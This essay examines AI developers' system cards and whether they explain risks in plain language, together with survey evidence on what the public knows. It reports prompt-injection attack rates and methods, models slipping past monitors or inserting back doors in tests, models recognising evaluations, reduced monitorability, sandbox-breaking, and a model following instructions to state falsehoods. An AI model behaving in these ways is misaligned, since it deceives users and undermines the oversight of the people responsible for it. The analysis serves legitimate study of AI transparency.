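# Public knowledge of AI capabilities and the developer's duty to disclose risks in plain language

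## System cards, plain language and the kinds of duty at issue

AI developers are the companies that build the models behind chatbots, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). They test each new model before release, and what they learn reaches the public in two forms. The long form is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests of capabilities, risks and safeguards. Don't Worry About the Vase's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* puts the card for Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, at more than 200 pages. The short form is a line of small print near the box where the user types. Gemini's reads "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it", which BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* describes as a persistent footnote.

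These notices change from time to time. In 2023, ChatGPT's notice read that it "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", which Willison (2023) called clearly inadequate in *ChatGPT should include inline tips*. ZDNET quoted a later version: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." A screenshot of ChatGPT's home screen in Kokal (2026), *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, has a line at the bottom about agreeing to terms and conditions, but it doesn't show what users see once a conversation has begun. Gemini's notice may also have changed. One blogger, in 500 Yojanas' *Gemini Is AI and Can Make Mistakes*, quotes it in the title, and if those words are the whole notice, it no longer advises users to double-check.

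Users who look can find somewhat more on the developers' help pages. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* has this advice: "Use ChatGPT as a first draft, not a final source." That is good advice about wrong answers, but the 200-page documents also deal with weapons, hacking and models that act against their developers' intentions.

### What developers publish

System cards mostly accompany frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at their time. The label is relative, so a model can lose it without changing. Anthropic (2025) described Claude Opus 4.5 as a frontier model in its system card. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model that the company released in October 2026, never had the label. Because Haiku was not at the frontier, Anthropic (2026) used only automated tests to check whether it could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and left out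 tests with human experts and participants. Anthropic explains this on its Transparency Hub, a website where it summarises its system cards in plainer language.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has the modest stated purpose of describing "a set of pre-deployment evaluations" area by area. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) sort the usual contents of such documents into four groups: what the system is for, details of the model and its training data, test results, and known limitations and biases. They consider the limitations perhaps the most useful part for an organisation deciding whether to adopt a system, because the organisation can add its own checks where it knows the system is weak.

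The word "system" matters because a model's behavior depends partly on what is built around it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues compare a model to an engine, which needs the rest of the car to go anywhere and drives differently depending on that car. Anthropic's own figures from a test of political even-handedness show such a difference. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 41.4% on acknowledging other points of view through the API, which software developers use to build Claude into their own products. It scored 60.2% on Anthropic's website, where standing instructions direct the model to engage even-handedly. Someone who read only the API figure would have the wrong idea of the product that most people use.

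In a paper posted in 2018 and published in 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, brief documents that describe what a machine-learning model is for and how well it performs. Meta extended the idea from models to whole systems. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023.

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish system cards for their frontier models. Practice elsewhere varies, as Sidhpurwala and colleagues found in 2025: Google favoured model cards and separate safety documents, Microsoft published Transparency Notes for its Copilot products, and Meta had a library of 22 system cards, many of them on how Facebook and Instagram rank what people see. Meta aimed to make its cards readable for general users. The lack of a standard format makes products hard to compare, but the documents are similar enough for researchers to treat them as one genre. *CAISS analysis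 of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared Anthropic's card with those of OpenAI and Google and judged all of them as technical reports on how a developer builds, evaluates and deploys a system.

A safety framework, as distinct from a system card, is a developer's published set of rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Under Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company sets thresholds for capabilities that would be dangerous, tests new models for them, and attaches safeguards to any model it judges to have reached one. One threshold, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help a person with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic treats Sonnet 5.5 as having reached it, and so runs automated filters designed to detect and block requests for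 that kind of help.

The rules leave room for judgment. Anthropic concluded that its larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, does not reach CB-2, the threshold above CB-1, yet gave it broader safeguards than Sonnet 5.5. Those safeguards also limit access to biology research that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 also falls short of CB-2, partly by inference from Opus 5.5, which is more capable on most tests. A reader who wants to know why a chatbot refuses a biology question needs both the framework, which sets out the rules, and the system card, which reports how the model was assessed under them.

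### Capabilities, risks and incidents

A demand that developers "disclose the dangers" is ambiguous because they could disclose at least three things. A capability is something a model can do, and a dangerous capability is one that could cause serious harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack. A risk is the prospect of harm, which depends on the capability, who has access to it, what safeguards are in place and how the model tends to behave. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside its permissions.

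Anthropic's summary of Sonnet 5.5 covers a capability, a risk and a set of incidents within a few paragraphs. The capability is the help the model could give someone trying to make a weapon. The risk is "alignment risk", Anthropic's name for the risk that a model behaves in ways the company did not intend. Anthropic raised its estimate of that risk from very low to low in August 2026 because incidents during cybersecurity tests, which it had recently disclosed, left it less certain about how its models behave. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and its sibling Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same mixture. In its summary, Anthropic reports the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it has released and notes the uncertainty that followed the incidents.

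Haiku 5.5 suggests that risk does not simply rise with capability. Anthropic found it much less capable than Opus 5.5 at speeding up AI research, and rated its alignment risk as low without adjusting the rating for its being a weaker model. One test behind the rating measured whether a model could do something harmful during an assigned job, such as leaving a back door in a computer system, without an automated monitor noticing. When the monitor could not read the model's reasoning, Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time and Opus 5.5 49%. Part of the gap came from the monitor catching more of Haiku's attempts, but part came from Haiku often declining to try, so the success rate reflects a model's disposition as well as its ability.

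Capability claims, incident reports and risk estimates differ in how easily a reader can check or understand them, which matters for disclosure. Someone with access to the model can in principle check a capability claim by testing. An incident is probably the easiest of the three to explain to someone outside the field, because it is a past event with a date and a sequence of steps. A risk estimate is harder to explain because a rating such as "low" is a judgment on a scale that the developer chose. If the rating rises, a reader who does not know the scale learns little more than the direction of the change.

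### Personal risk and public risk

The dangers also differ in whether a user can reduce them. Personal risks are those a user can reduce by using the product differently, and the standard example is a false answer that sounds right. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* warns that Claude can produce quotes that look authoritative but have no basis in fact. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* advises users not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial guidance. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* may be the most useful of these notices, because it helps students decide which answers to check. It explains that errors are more likely when a question is ambiguous, when the details are complex or very specific, or when the answer depends on recent events.

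A public risk affects people whether or not they use the product, and however carefully they use it. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to help break into a hospital's computers. The patients whose operations the hospital cancels may never have used the chatbot, and double-checking its answers would not have protected them. Developers do tell users something about their defences against this kind of harm. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that automated checks may delay or withhold some answers, and that seeing such a notice does not by itself mean the user broke the rules. This helps a biology student understand a slow reply, but gives her no way to make the attack on the hospital less likely.

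A warning can therefore help a user avoid personal risks but not public ones. Any case for telling her about public risks has to rest on what she can do in another role, perhaps as a voter, a parent or an employee.

Some risks are both personal and public. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to complete a task, for example by browsing or running code. If an agent reads email, an attacker can hide instructions in a message, such as an order to forward the user's private correspondence. This is called prompt injection. Anthropic reports results for Haiku 5.5 on a prompt injection test that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government bodies. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 7.1% of the time, compared with 83.2% against the older Haiku 4.5. The 7.1% is an average, and the rate was 0.2% when the model was writing code and 24.4% when it was operating a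 computer through the screen. Anthropic adds extra protections in its products that were not part of this test, so the rate that customers face should be lower. The risk is personal for the user because, if she knew how much the rates differ, she could let the agent write code but keep it away from her inbox, and it is public for the friend whose letters are in that inbox.

### What counts as plain language

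Plain language requires more than short words. The International Plain Language Federation and its three founding bodies adopted a definition in 2014, and the Federation's *What is plain language?* describes how it became the basis of a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO published the first part, ISO 24495-1, in 2023. Our Languages' *The ISO plain language standard*, a Canadian government page, defines a text as plain if its wording, structure and design are clear enough for its intended readers to easily find what they need, understand it and use it.

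Whether a text is in plain language depends on whether its intended readers can find, understand and use the information in it. A system card might meet that test for security researchers and fail it for everyone else. Gemini's notice is easy to find and understand, since it is always on the screen and a child could read it. It is harder to use, because it does not tell the user which answers to check or how to check them. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) found that survey respondents disliked general warnings of this kind and viewed guidance on checking results more favourably.

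Much of Anthropic's Transparency Hub is in plain language. Anthropic explains what "hallucinate" means, what an agent is and how an attacker can hide instructions in an email. But it also writes that "Autonomy threat model 1 is applicable to Claude Sonnet 5.5" without explaining the term, and compares two models that scored 167.93 and 169.12 on its own capability index. A reader without training could find both statements but would struggle to use either.

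### Kinds of duty and the three views

Whether developers *owe* people such an account is a separate matter from whether they could write one, and "owe" has several meanings.

A moral duty applies whether or not any law backs it. A landlord who knows a staircase is rotten ought to tell the tenant, even in a country with no housing code. The corresponding claim about AI is that if a company knows of a danger in its product, and knows that the people exposed to it are unaware, it is obligated to tell them for that reason alone.

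A legal duty is one that a court or a regulator can enforce. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian tribunal case. A customer had relied on incorrect information about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada argued that the chatbot itself was responsible. The tribunal called the argument "remarkable", treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline responsible.

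That duty was to take reasonable care to give customers accurate information, which is quite different from a duty to describe what a model can do when misused. It also applied to a company that offered a chatbot to its customers. Legal 500 lists as unsettled both the responsibility of an outside AI supplier and which warnings or disclaimers will be effective. Statutes that require developers to disclose risks are separate and differ by jurisdiction.

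A voluntary commitment is a promise that a developer makes without a law requiring it, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2023. The developer chooses what to promise and can usually revise it. The commitment still matters, because people who reasonably rely on a public promise have a moral complaint if the company breaks it, and legislators can later write the same promise into law. Different kinds of duty can also be owed to different audiences. A company might fully meet its legal duty by sending a report to a regulator, but that would leave open whether it also owed its users a plain account.

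The debate includes three views of what developers owe. The first is that developers must tell users directly, in language they can follow, about the serious risks developers know of. The second is that they should give detailed information about those risks to experts and officials, who can judge it and act on the public's behalf. The third is that they should put their effort into making products safer, so that people's safety does not depend on reading a warning.

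## What a system card tells a reader without technical training

Anyone can read a system card for free, so a developer could argue that it has already told its users what it knows. The strength of that argument depends on how much a reader without technical training would learn from the card. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from the first week of September 2026, are a fair test. Each covers what its developer then called its most capable model.

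### Length and layout

The contents list of Anthropic's card runs to page 210. The introduction starts on page 11, after a four-page executive summary and five pages of contents. The longest section, at 49 pages, is on alignment, and 27 pages are on the model's own welfare, including how it regards its circumstances. The part on factual hallucinations, the false answers that on-screen notices are about, starts on page 122 and takes up about a page. Page counts are a crude measure of how much attention Anthropic gave a topic, because one chart can report a result that took months to get. But they affect how likely a reader is to come across the topic.

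OpenAI publishes its card as a long web page with numbered sections and keeps editing it. By the end of September, the company had logged six changes. One corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because OpenAI had misconfigured the original runs. Someone who read the card on launch day saw the wrong scores and would have to check the page again to learn of the correction.

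These are some questions an ordinary user might have, with the place where each card starts to deal with them:

| Question | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Does it make things up? | page 122 | section 7 |
| How does it respond to someone who is suicidal? | page 66 | section 6.2 |
| What protections are there for children? | page 64 | section 4.1.2 |
| Can someone else's hidden instructions take it over? | page 81 | section 5.2 |
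| How good are its answers about health? | page 198 | section 6.1 |

The card contains the answers, but a reader has to know to look under the heading "Indirect prompt injection". Experience with earlier cards helps. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the card for Anthropic's November models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, and says he has reviewed so many cards that he now concentrates on what is new. The section numbers in his review match those of the Fable 5.1 card, with prompt injection again at 5.2, so a regular reader can go straight to it. Most users have never opened a card, so they have no earlier one to compare it with.

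### What the summary offers

The summary of the Fable 5.1 card has at least two findings that a user could act on. The model declines to answer factual questions less often than Claude Mythos 5 did, so it gives more right answers and also more wrong ones. This matters to people who trust a chatbot because it sometimes admits that it doesn't know. The model is also "less honest under pressure" than recent Claude models. By this Anthropic means that it more often follows standing instructions from whoever built the product (the system prompt) to state something false, if it judges that the falsehood would do little harm. A shop's chatbot might therefore tell a customer a small untruth because the shop asked for one.

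Both findings are on page 4, in a paragraph that also covers a security flaw in a test environment and the model's control over its own written reasoning. A patient reader would find them but probably wouldn't see what they meant for her, since the paragraph doesn't mention shops or customers.

A more serious example comes from the summary of an earlier card, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, where Anthropic reported on page 3 that some of the model's responses to users talking about suicide and self-harm had got worse. The company largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its own website. Readers have to work out for themselves that someone using the same model through another company's app would benefit only if that company gave the model similar instructions.

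Sometimes the difficulty is an ordinary word used in a special sense. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training could run covert influence campaigns on simulated social media. The model scored 29.5 out of 32 on a campaign to discourage people from voting and 28.5 on one to inflame political divisions. Both scores are near the top of the scale, but Anthropic calls the result "inconclusive", which most people would take to mean a middling score. It uses the word because the test can no longer separate one strong model from another, and because Claude simulated the targets, so nobody knows how well the campaigns would work on real people. The fully trained model refused the tasks. All of this is in the card, and readers could get most of it from the summary if they knew that a "saturated" test is one where scores are already too close to the maximum to show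 further improvement.

### Measuring readability

The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates how hard a text is to read, expressed as an American school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Long sentences and long words both raise the grade. A text with 30 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word scores 11.7 + 22.42 − 15.59, or about 18.5, which is more than six years past the end of high school. A text with 12 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word scores 4.68 + 16.52 − 15.59, or about 5.6, which an eleven-year-old could read.

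Two neighbouring sentences in the Fable 5.1 summary show how much the grade can vary within one paragraph. The first begins "On alignment risks" and continues "we now assess the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low". It has 17 words and 25 syllables, which gives a grade of 8.4. In the second, Anthropic attributes the change to the incidents it had disclosed. That sentence has 26 words and 57 syllables, counting the year 2026 as five, which gives a grade of 20.4. Together, the two sentences have a grade of 15.3.

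By this measure, the first sentence is much easier than the second, and a fourteen-year-old could read it. But she couldn't judge it without knowing what counts as catastrophic, what period the claim covers, and whether "low" is closer to one in a hundred or one in a million. The formula counts words and syllables, so a vague claim in short words scores well.

The second sentence is hard to read but could easily be changed to "We are less sure than before because of what our models did in some security tests." This version has a reading grade of 6.9 and omits little except the name of the report that discusses the incidents. It also gives readers a reason to ask what the models did. Shortening the first sentence would not help as much, because it would still lack an explanation of the scale. Reading grades are useful for finding needlessly complex sentences, but only a test on actual readers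 can show whether they understand the claim.

### One finding, from card to plain sentence

Prompt injection is one of the most useful subjects in a system card for anyone who lets an agent read their email or browse for them, but it can be hard to find. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Boris Cherny, who works on Claude at the company, called its resistance to prompt injection more exciting than any of the scores and admitted that the result was "a bit buried in the system card". Willison (2026), who quoted him, directed readers to page 73.

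The summary for Fable 5.1 calls it the company's most robust model so far on an outside benchmark but gives no rate. The rates start on page 83. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attack succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. The card's figures add up to five successes in 7,124 runs. As with Haiku 5.5, the average combines very different rates. With 15 attempts, the rate was 0.3% when the model was writing code and 4.1% when it was operating a computer through the screen.

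Anthropic also reports a much harder test. Gray Swan built an automated attacker that learns from its failures, and gave it 200 attempts at each of 40 coding jobs. With Anthropic's product protections on, 2.05% of the attempts succeeded. The attacker succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 jobs.

A writer could turn that into either of these plain sentences:

- The agent obeyed hidden instructions about once in every 50 attempts.
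- The attacker got its way at least once in nearly half of the jobs.

Both are accurate descriptions of the same runs. The first sounds fairly safe and the second doesn't.

An attack can be much more likely to succeed over many attempts than on a single one, because small chances add up. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of working each time, and the attacker makes 50 independent attempts. The agent has a 99% chance of resisting each attempt, so its chance of resisting all 50 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 61%. The chance that at least one attempt works is therefore about 39%. In general, if each attempt has a chance p of working, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

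The formula makes a strong assumption that attempts are independent, which doesn't hold in the coding test. If every attempt had the same independent 2.05% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed about 98% of the time. The attacker succeeded at least once in only 45% of the jobs. Successes must have been bunched, with the attack working repeatedly on some jobs and failing all 200 times on others. The formula can therefore greatly overstate the danger when some jobs are much harder to attack than others. It is still useful for correcting readers who take 2% per attempt to mean 2% overall. A user also can't learn from an average like this which of her own tasks are most vulnerable.

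A low rate can also mean many cases when many people use a product. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found the model getting around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the responses checked. At that rate, a million responses could include up to 100 such cases.

### What the plain sentence leaves out

Some of the conditions that "once in every 50 attempts" leaves out would make a reader less worried. Gray Swan had trained its attacker on the same 40 jobs, using earlier Claude models. Anthropic calls the set-up deliberately permissive, because real attackers seldom know the details of the system they attack and are more likely to get caught if they keep trying.

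Attacks can also succeed more often than 2.05% of the time, because that figure applies when probes inspect what the agent reads before the agent acts on it. Without the probes, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker got through in 31 of the 40 jobs. If a company builds its own product on Claude, the risk to its customers might be closer to these higher figures, depending on which protections the company adds.

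Some of the results for Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's benchmark come partly from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in its place when Anthropic's filters block a request about cybersecurity or biology. This happened in about half of the coding runs. It made little difference to the success rate, but a reader would reasonably assume that a figure for Fable 5.1 described that model alone.

The figures also go out of date, even for a model that hasn't changed. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark as 2.0%. The Fable 5.1 card, less than six weeks later, gives it as 4.8%. By then the benchmark had nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, and Anthropic had changed how it ran the test. Both figures are correct, but the 2.0% came from an easier version of the test.

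The Decoder's article also shows how a headline can omit the conditions behind a finding. It reported that attacks on Opus 5 through web pages had failed in all 129 test scenarios. The article explains that this held only with an extra layer of protection called Auto Mode. Without it, the attack success rate was 3.7%, and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, did better at 0.93%. The headline mentions none of this. Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios also doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, a true rate of 2.3% would produce no successful attacks in 129 trials about one time in 20.

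All such tests are also uncertain because a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November models voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. Because this uncertainty is hard to quantify, a one-line summary can easily omit it.

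Comparing products is harder still. OpenAI reports two results for Astra. In its own test, the model resisted 99.79% of hidden instructions, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0%. The two tests use different attacks, so applying the formula above to the first figure gives about 3.1% after 15 attempts, not 8.5%. A reader might also compare Astra's 8.5% with Fable 5.1's 1.0%, since the benchmarks are nearly the same size, at 1,810 and 1,804 attacks. The comparison favours Fable 5.1, especially as Anthropic had left out its protections specific to prompt injection and OpenAI had its safeguards on. But the two companies may have run different versions of the benchmark, so the exact gap means little.

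None of this makes a plain account impossible. Something like the following keeps the finding and the most important condition, and has a grade of 4.8:

> Someone can hide instructions in a page or file that your agent reads. In tests, almost all of these attacks failed, but an attacker who had 200 tries at each of 40 jobs succeeded in 18 of them. Real attackers usually get fewer tries. It's safer to have the agent check with you before it sends or buys anything.

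It still omits the protections, the older model and the fact that all 40 jobs were coding jobs. A user could manage without knowing about the older model. The fact that the jobs were all coding matters more, because she may be planning to use the agent for her email, and coding results are a poor guide to how well it handles email.

### The developers' own shorter versions

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra has seven points in under 1,000 words and is nearly identical to the first section of the system card. Its best passage explains "Critical" cyber capability in words most adults could follow: with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also kept some bad news in the overview, stating that Astra's "monitorability has decreased", which means it has become harder to catch the model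 misbehaving by reading its reasoning. But the overview also uses the terms "steganographic CoT reasoning" and "Pareto improvement", so OpenAI seems to have shortened the card without rewriting it for a different audience.

The seven points also omit most of the figures. OpenAI describes the model as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection but gives neither the 99.79% nor the 8.5%. It introduces the points as "the most important things to know about the safety of this launch", yet none of them covers false answers or the quality of medical advice. That choice is defensible for the launch as a whole, since a model that can break into well-protected systems matters more than a wrong answer about a rash, but it leaves out the information a user needs to decide what to check.

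One small omission from the overview is the sentence that ends the card's point about alignment, which directs readers to the limits of the evidence, including the possibility that the model recognised the tests. OpenAI's launch page is even more confident than the overview. It says customers can delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment", and reports a test in which the older model went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra did so 0% of the time. The card describes what appears to be the same test, with a figure of 55.4% for the older model at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI cautions in the card that Astra's 0% is limited evidence about other tasks, because the test involved two planted targets in unusually difficult hacking exercises.

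Anthropic's Transparency Hub is better on personal risks. The company promises "accessible highlights" there, and the entries for Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 keep some of the rates. The hub gives less detail about what the models can do. In the entry for Claude Opus 4.7, the capabilities row refers the reader to section 8 of the system card, at least in a copy of Anthropic's page. Launch announcements are shorter still. Anthropic says in the opening safety paragraph of *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model is more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection and "still has limits", and links to the card for the details. One of those details, in the card's summary, is that the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison when Anthropic tested it as an agent without its extra safeguards.

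All of these are pages on the companies' websites. The notice in ChatGPT that ZDNET quoted advises users to check important information but doesn't mention a safety overview. Someone who only types into the chat box would probably never see one.

While using the product, she may see the agent stop to ask for her approval. OpenAI gives Astra a confirmation policy that tells it when to do this, for example before some purchases. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The policy cut the rate of unauthorized transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but the rate of data leaks did not improve. It was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. Because OpenAI made the tests hard on purpose, the rates in normal use should be lower. Still, a user whose agent asks for approval before each purchase might assume that it would also ask before sharing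 her files, and these figures are a reason not to count on that.

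## What the public knows about AI capabilities and risks

People who never open a system card can still learn about AI from the news, colleagues or using it. In the United States, nearly everyone has heard of AI, and most people know it makes mistakes. Pollsters have rarely asked whether people know what the strongest systems can do or what dangers developers have found in testing, so public knowledge of these is much less clear.

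### Having heard of AI

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96% of them had heard or read at least a little about AI. The share who had heard a lot was 48%, up from 26% in 2022, but it had already reached 47% in Pew's 2025 survey. The one-point rise since then is too small to mean much in a survey of this size, and Pew had also dropped a short preamble to the question.

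Awareness of chatbots has grown faster. The share of adults who had heard a lot about products like ChatGPT and Gemini rose from 28% in August 2024 to 44% in February 2026. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind at the mention of AI, about three in ten people named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*.

Only 18% of adults said they were extremely or very confident in their ability to use a chatbot, but 51% don't use chatbots at all. Among those who do, nearly four in ten are highly confident, and about one in six have little or no confidence.

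All these figures are self-reported. Someone who has heard a lot about AI may have heard much that is false, and a confident user may be good at getting a chatbot to write letters but bad at noticing when it makes something up. People can also know more than they think. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) describes a study of the Australian public in 2020 in which most participants had a sufficient working understanding of AI, even if they considered themselves ignorant of it. The study predates ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence of what Australians know now, but it is a reason not to treat self-ratings as measures of actual knowledge.

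People may not know how often they use AI. In Pew's survey, 36% thought they interacted with it at least several times a day. The true share could be higher. Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* points out that millions of people encounter AI without realising it, in search summaries, customer-service bots and hidden features of apps.

### Knowing that AI makes mistakes

Kelley and colleagues, who work at Google and the Ad Council Research Institute, surveyed 1,503 people in May 2025. Their sample matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and income. Seventy percent said that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, makes mistakes at least sometimes. Another 18% said it rarely does, and 2% said it never does. Users and non-users gave broadly similar answers, so many people seem to have learned this without seeing a mistake themselves.

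Respondents were less accurate about what the mistakes look like. More than half thought AI sometimes or often makes typing and grammatical errors. The 30% who said it never does were closer to the truth, because chatbots seldom misspell anything and their false answers usually come in fluent English. A reader who treats good spelling as a sign of care could therefore easily trust a false answer.

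Kelley and colleagues also asked whether people check what AI tells them. Of the 890 who gave a relevant answer, 75% said they do at least some of the time. But 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know, which misses false answers that sound right. Others saw no need to check, in some cases because they believed that AI draws on the entire internet. Many chatbots can search the web, but their answers still need checking.

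Compared with people who weren't familiar with generative AI, those who were very familiar with it had 2.64 times the odds of saying that it often makes mistakes. This figure is adjusted for differences in how much people used AI and how they felt about it.

An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. If 20% of the unfamiliar group said that AI often makes mistakes, their odds of saying so would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 2.64 gives the very familiar group odds of 0.66, or a probability of about 40%. That group would then be about twice as likely to say so, not 2.64 times as likely.

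The very familiar respondents also had 2.34 times the odds of high trust in AI's results, even though they expected more mistakes. This may be because they have learned which tasks AI does well and were thinking of those tasks when they answered the question about trust.

### Failures that come to mind

Kelley and colleagues listed some common mistakes and asked people how often they happen. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), Li, Bickersteth and colleagues instead asked people to think of failures themselves. In August 2025, they recruited 960 Americans online and gave each person one of 24 short scenarios about an invented chatbot called Waso.

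In one scenario, you are cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and ask Waso for nut-free recipes. About half of the participants read only a description like this and wrote down something that could go wrong. The others also read what did go wrong. In this case, Waso suggested a recipe with a cereal containing nuts. They then judged how likely something similar was to happen in the real world. The researchers wrote two scenarios for each of 12 types of failure, basing many on real incidents. Eight people with training in responsible AI, seven of them students, checked whether each scenario fitted its type.

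Before reading a scenario, participants also gave an opinion of AI's capabilities and explained it. The table has the share of answers that mentioned each type of failure:

| Type of failure | Explaining an opinion of AI's capabilities | Saying what could go wrong in a scenario |
|---|---|---|
| False claims presented as fact | 15.3% | 26.7% |
| Poor or unsatisfactory output | 10.5% | 27.8% |
| Malicious use | rare | rare |
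| Improper collection or use of data | rare | rare |

Participants also said little about developers failing to explain a system's limits or to foresee how people would use it. Li and colleagues conclude that people are aware of failures they can see in the output, but often unaware of those caused by design and release choices. This makes sense, because a user can see a wrong answer but not where the developer got its training data. Non-users mentioned data collection more often than users did, and Li and colleagues suggest that objections to it are one reason some people refuse to use AI.

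Participants may have known about dangers they rarely mentioned, since the question asked only for "something" that could go wrong. A participant who wrote about nuts in the recipe had answered it fully, whatever else she knew. Most scenarios also cast the participant as the user, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may have discouraged people from thinking of users as a source of harm. People can recognise a danger when they read about it, even if they would not have thought to mention it. Participants who read about a failure tended to rate it as more likely if it came from how people use AI, and everyone who read about students handing in AI-written essays against their teacher's rules thought it very likely.

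Survey results depend heavily on how the question is asked, even for AI's best-known weakness. When Kelley and colleagues asked directly, 70% said that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. When Li and colleagues asked what could go wrong in a scenario, 26.7% of answers mentioned false claims. Kelley and colleagues also cite an earlier Pew survey, from June 2025, in which 3% of respondents volunteered AI's mistakes as their reason for rating its risks to society as very high. These results are compatible because the questions differed, but quoting only one could make the public look either well informed or oblivious.

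In Li and colleagues' sample, 93% had used at least one generative AI tool, whereas about half of the adults in Pew's survey don't use chatbots. Each version of each scenario in Li and colleagues' study also had only about 20 readers, so one person could change that version's result by about five percentage points. The study is better evidence of which failures users think of than of what Americans in general know.

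### What the strongest systems can do

Several people who follow AI closely argue that the public judges it by the wrong products. Shumer (2026), an AI entrepreneur, wrote in February that most people use free versions that are more than a year behind what paying customers have. He believes they therefore underestimate AI and don't prepare for what it will do.

In April, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made a similar argument, which Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. Karpathy gave the example that OpenAI's free voice assistant can get very simple questions wrong while its most expensive coding tool works for an hour on a difficult job. Willison had noticed that ChatGPT's voice mode gave April 2024 as the date its knowledge ended, two years earlier. He thought many people would miss this because it feels as if the AI you can talk to should be the smartest one.

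Few people pay for the better versions of AI chatbots. Axios reports that OpenAI has more than 50 million paying subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT, or about one in 18. Even paying customers may not see what the newest models can do, because developers design these models for long jobs in coding, research and cybersecurity, while the most common use among Americans is looking up basic information.

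The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly observation. Karpathy relied on what he saw in his social media feed, and Willison on a product's description of itself. Axios claims that the names and scores of the leading models mean nothing to most Americans, but cites no survey to support this. Shumer goes further, saying that anyone who still doubts AI's progress hasn't used the current models, has a motive to play it down, or is thinking of an experience from 2024. This leaves out people who use the latest models every day and still aren't impressed.

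It also leaves out the half of US adults who don't use chatbots. Some may have tried a free version once and given up, which would fit Shumer's account. Others must have formed their views from the news, films or other people, and free access to a better model wouldn't change those views unless they used it.

Existing surveys give the argument some support. In Li and colleagues' study, most non-users had negative opinions of AI's capabilities, while users overwhelmingly had positive ones, and those who considered themselves proficient were the most positive. But this could be because people who think little of AI don't bother to use it. The researchers also asked whether participants paid for an AI tool, which would have been a more relevant basis for comparison, but they compared opinions by self-rated proficiency instead. Experience also doesn't simply raise people's opinion of AI, since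 Kelley and colleagues found that the people most familiar with it were more likely to say that it often makes mistakes.

A better survey would ask people whether the best current system can do particular tasks, and compare their answers with test results. One question could be about the hacking ability that OpenAI rates as "Critical" in GPT-6 Astra. The survey would also need to record which products each person uses. Even if paying customers gave more accurate answers, the reason might be that they also read more about AI.

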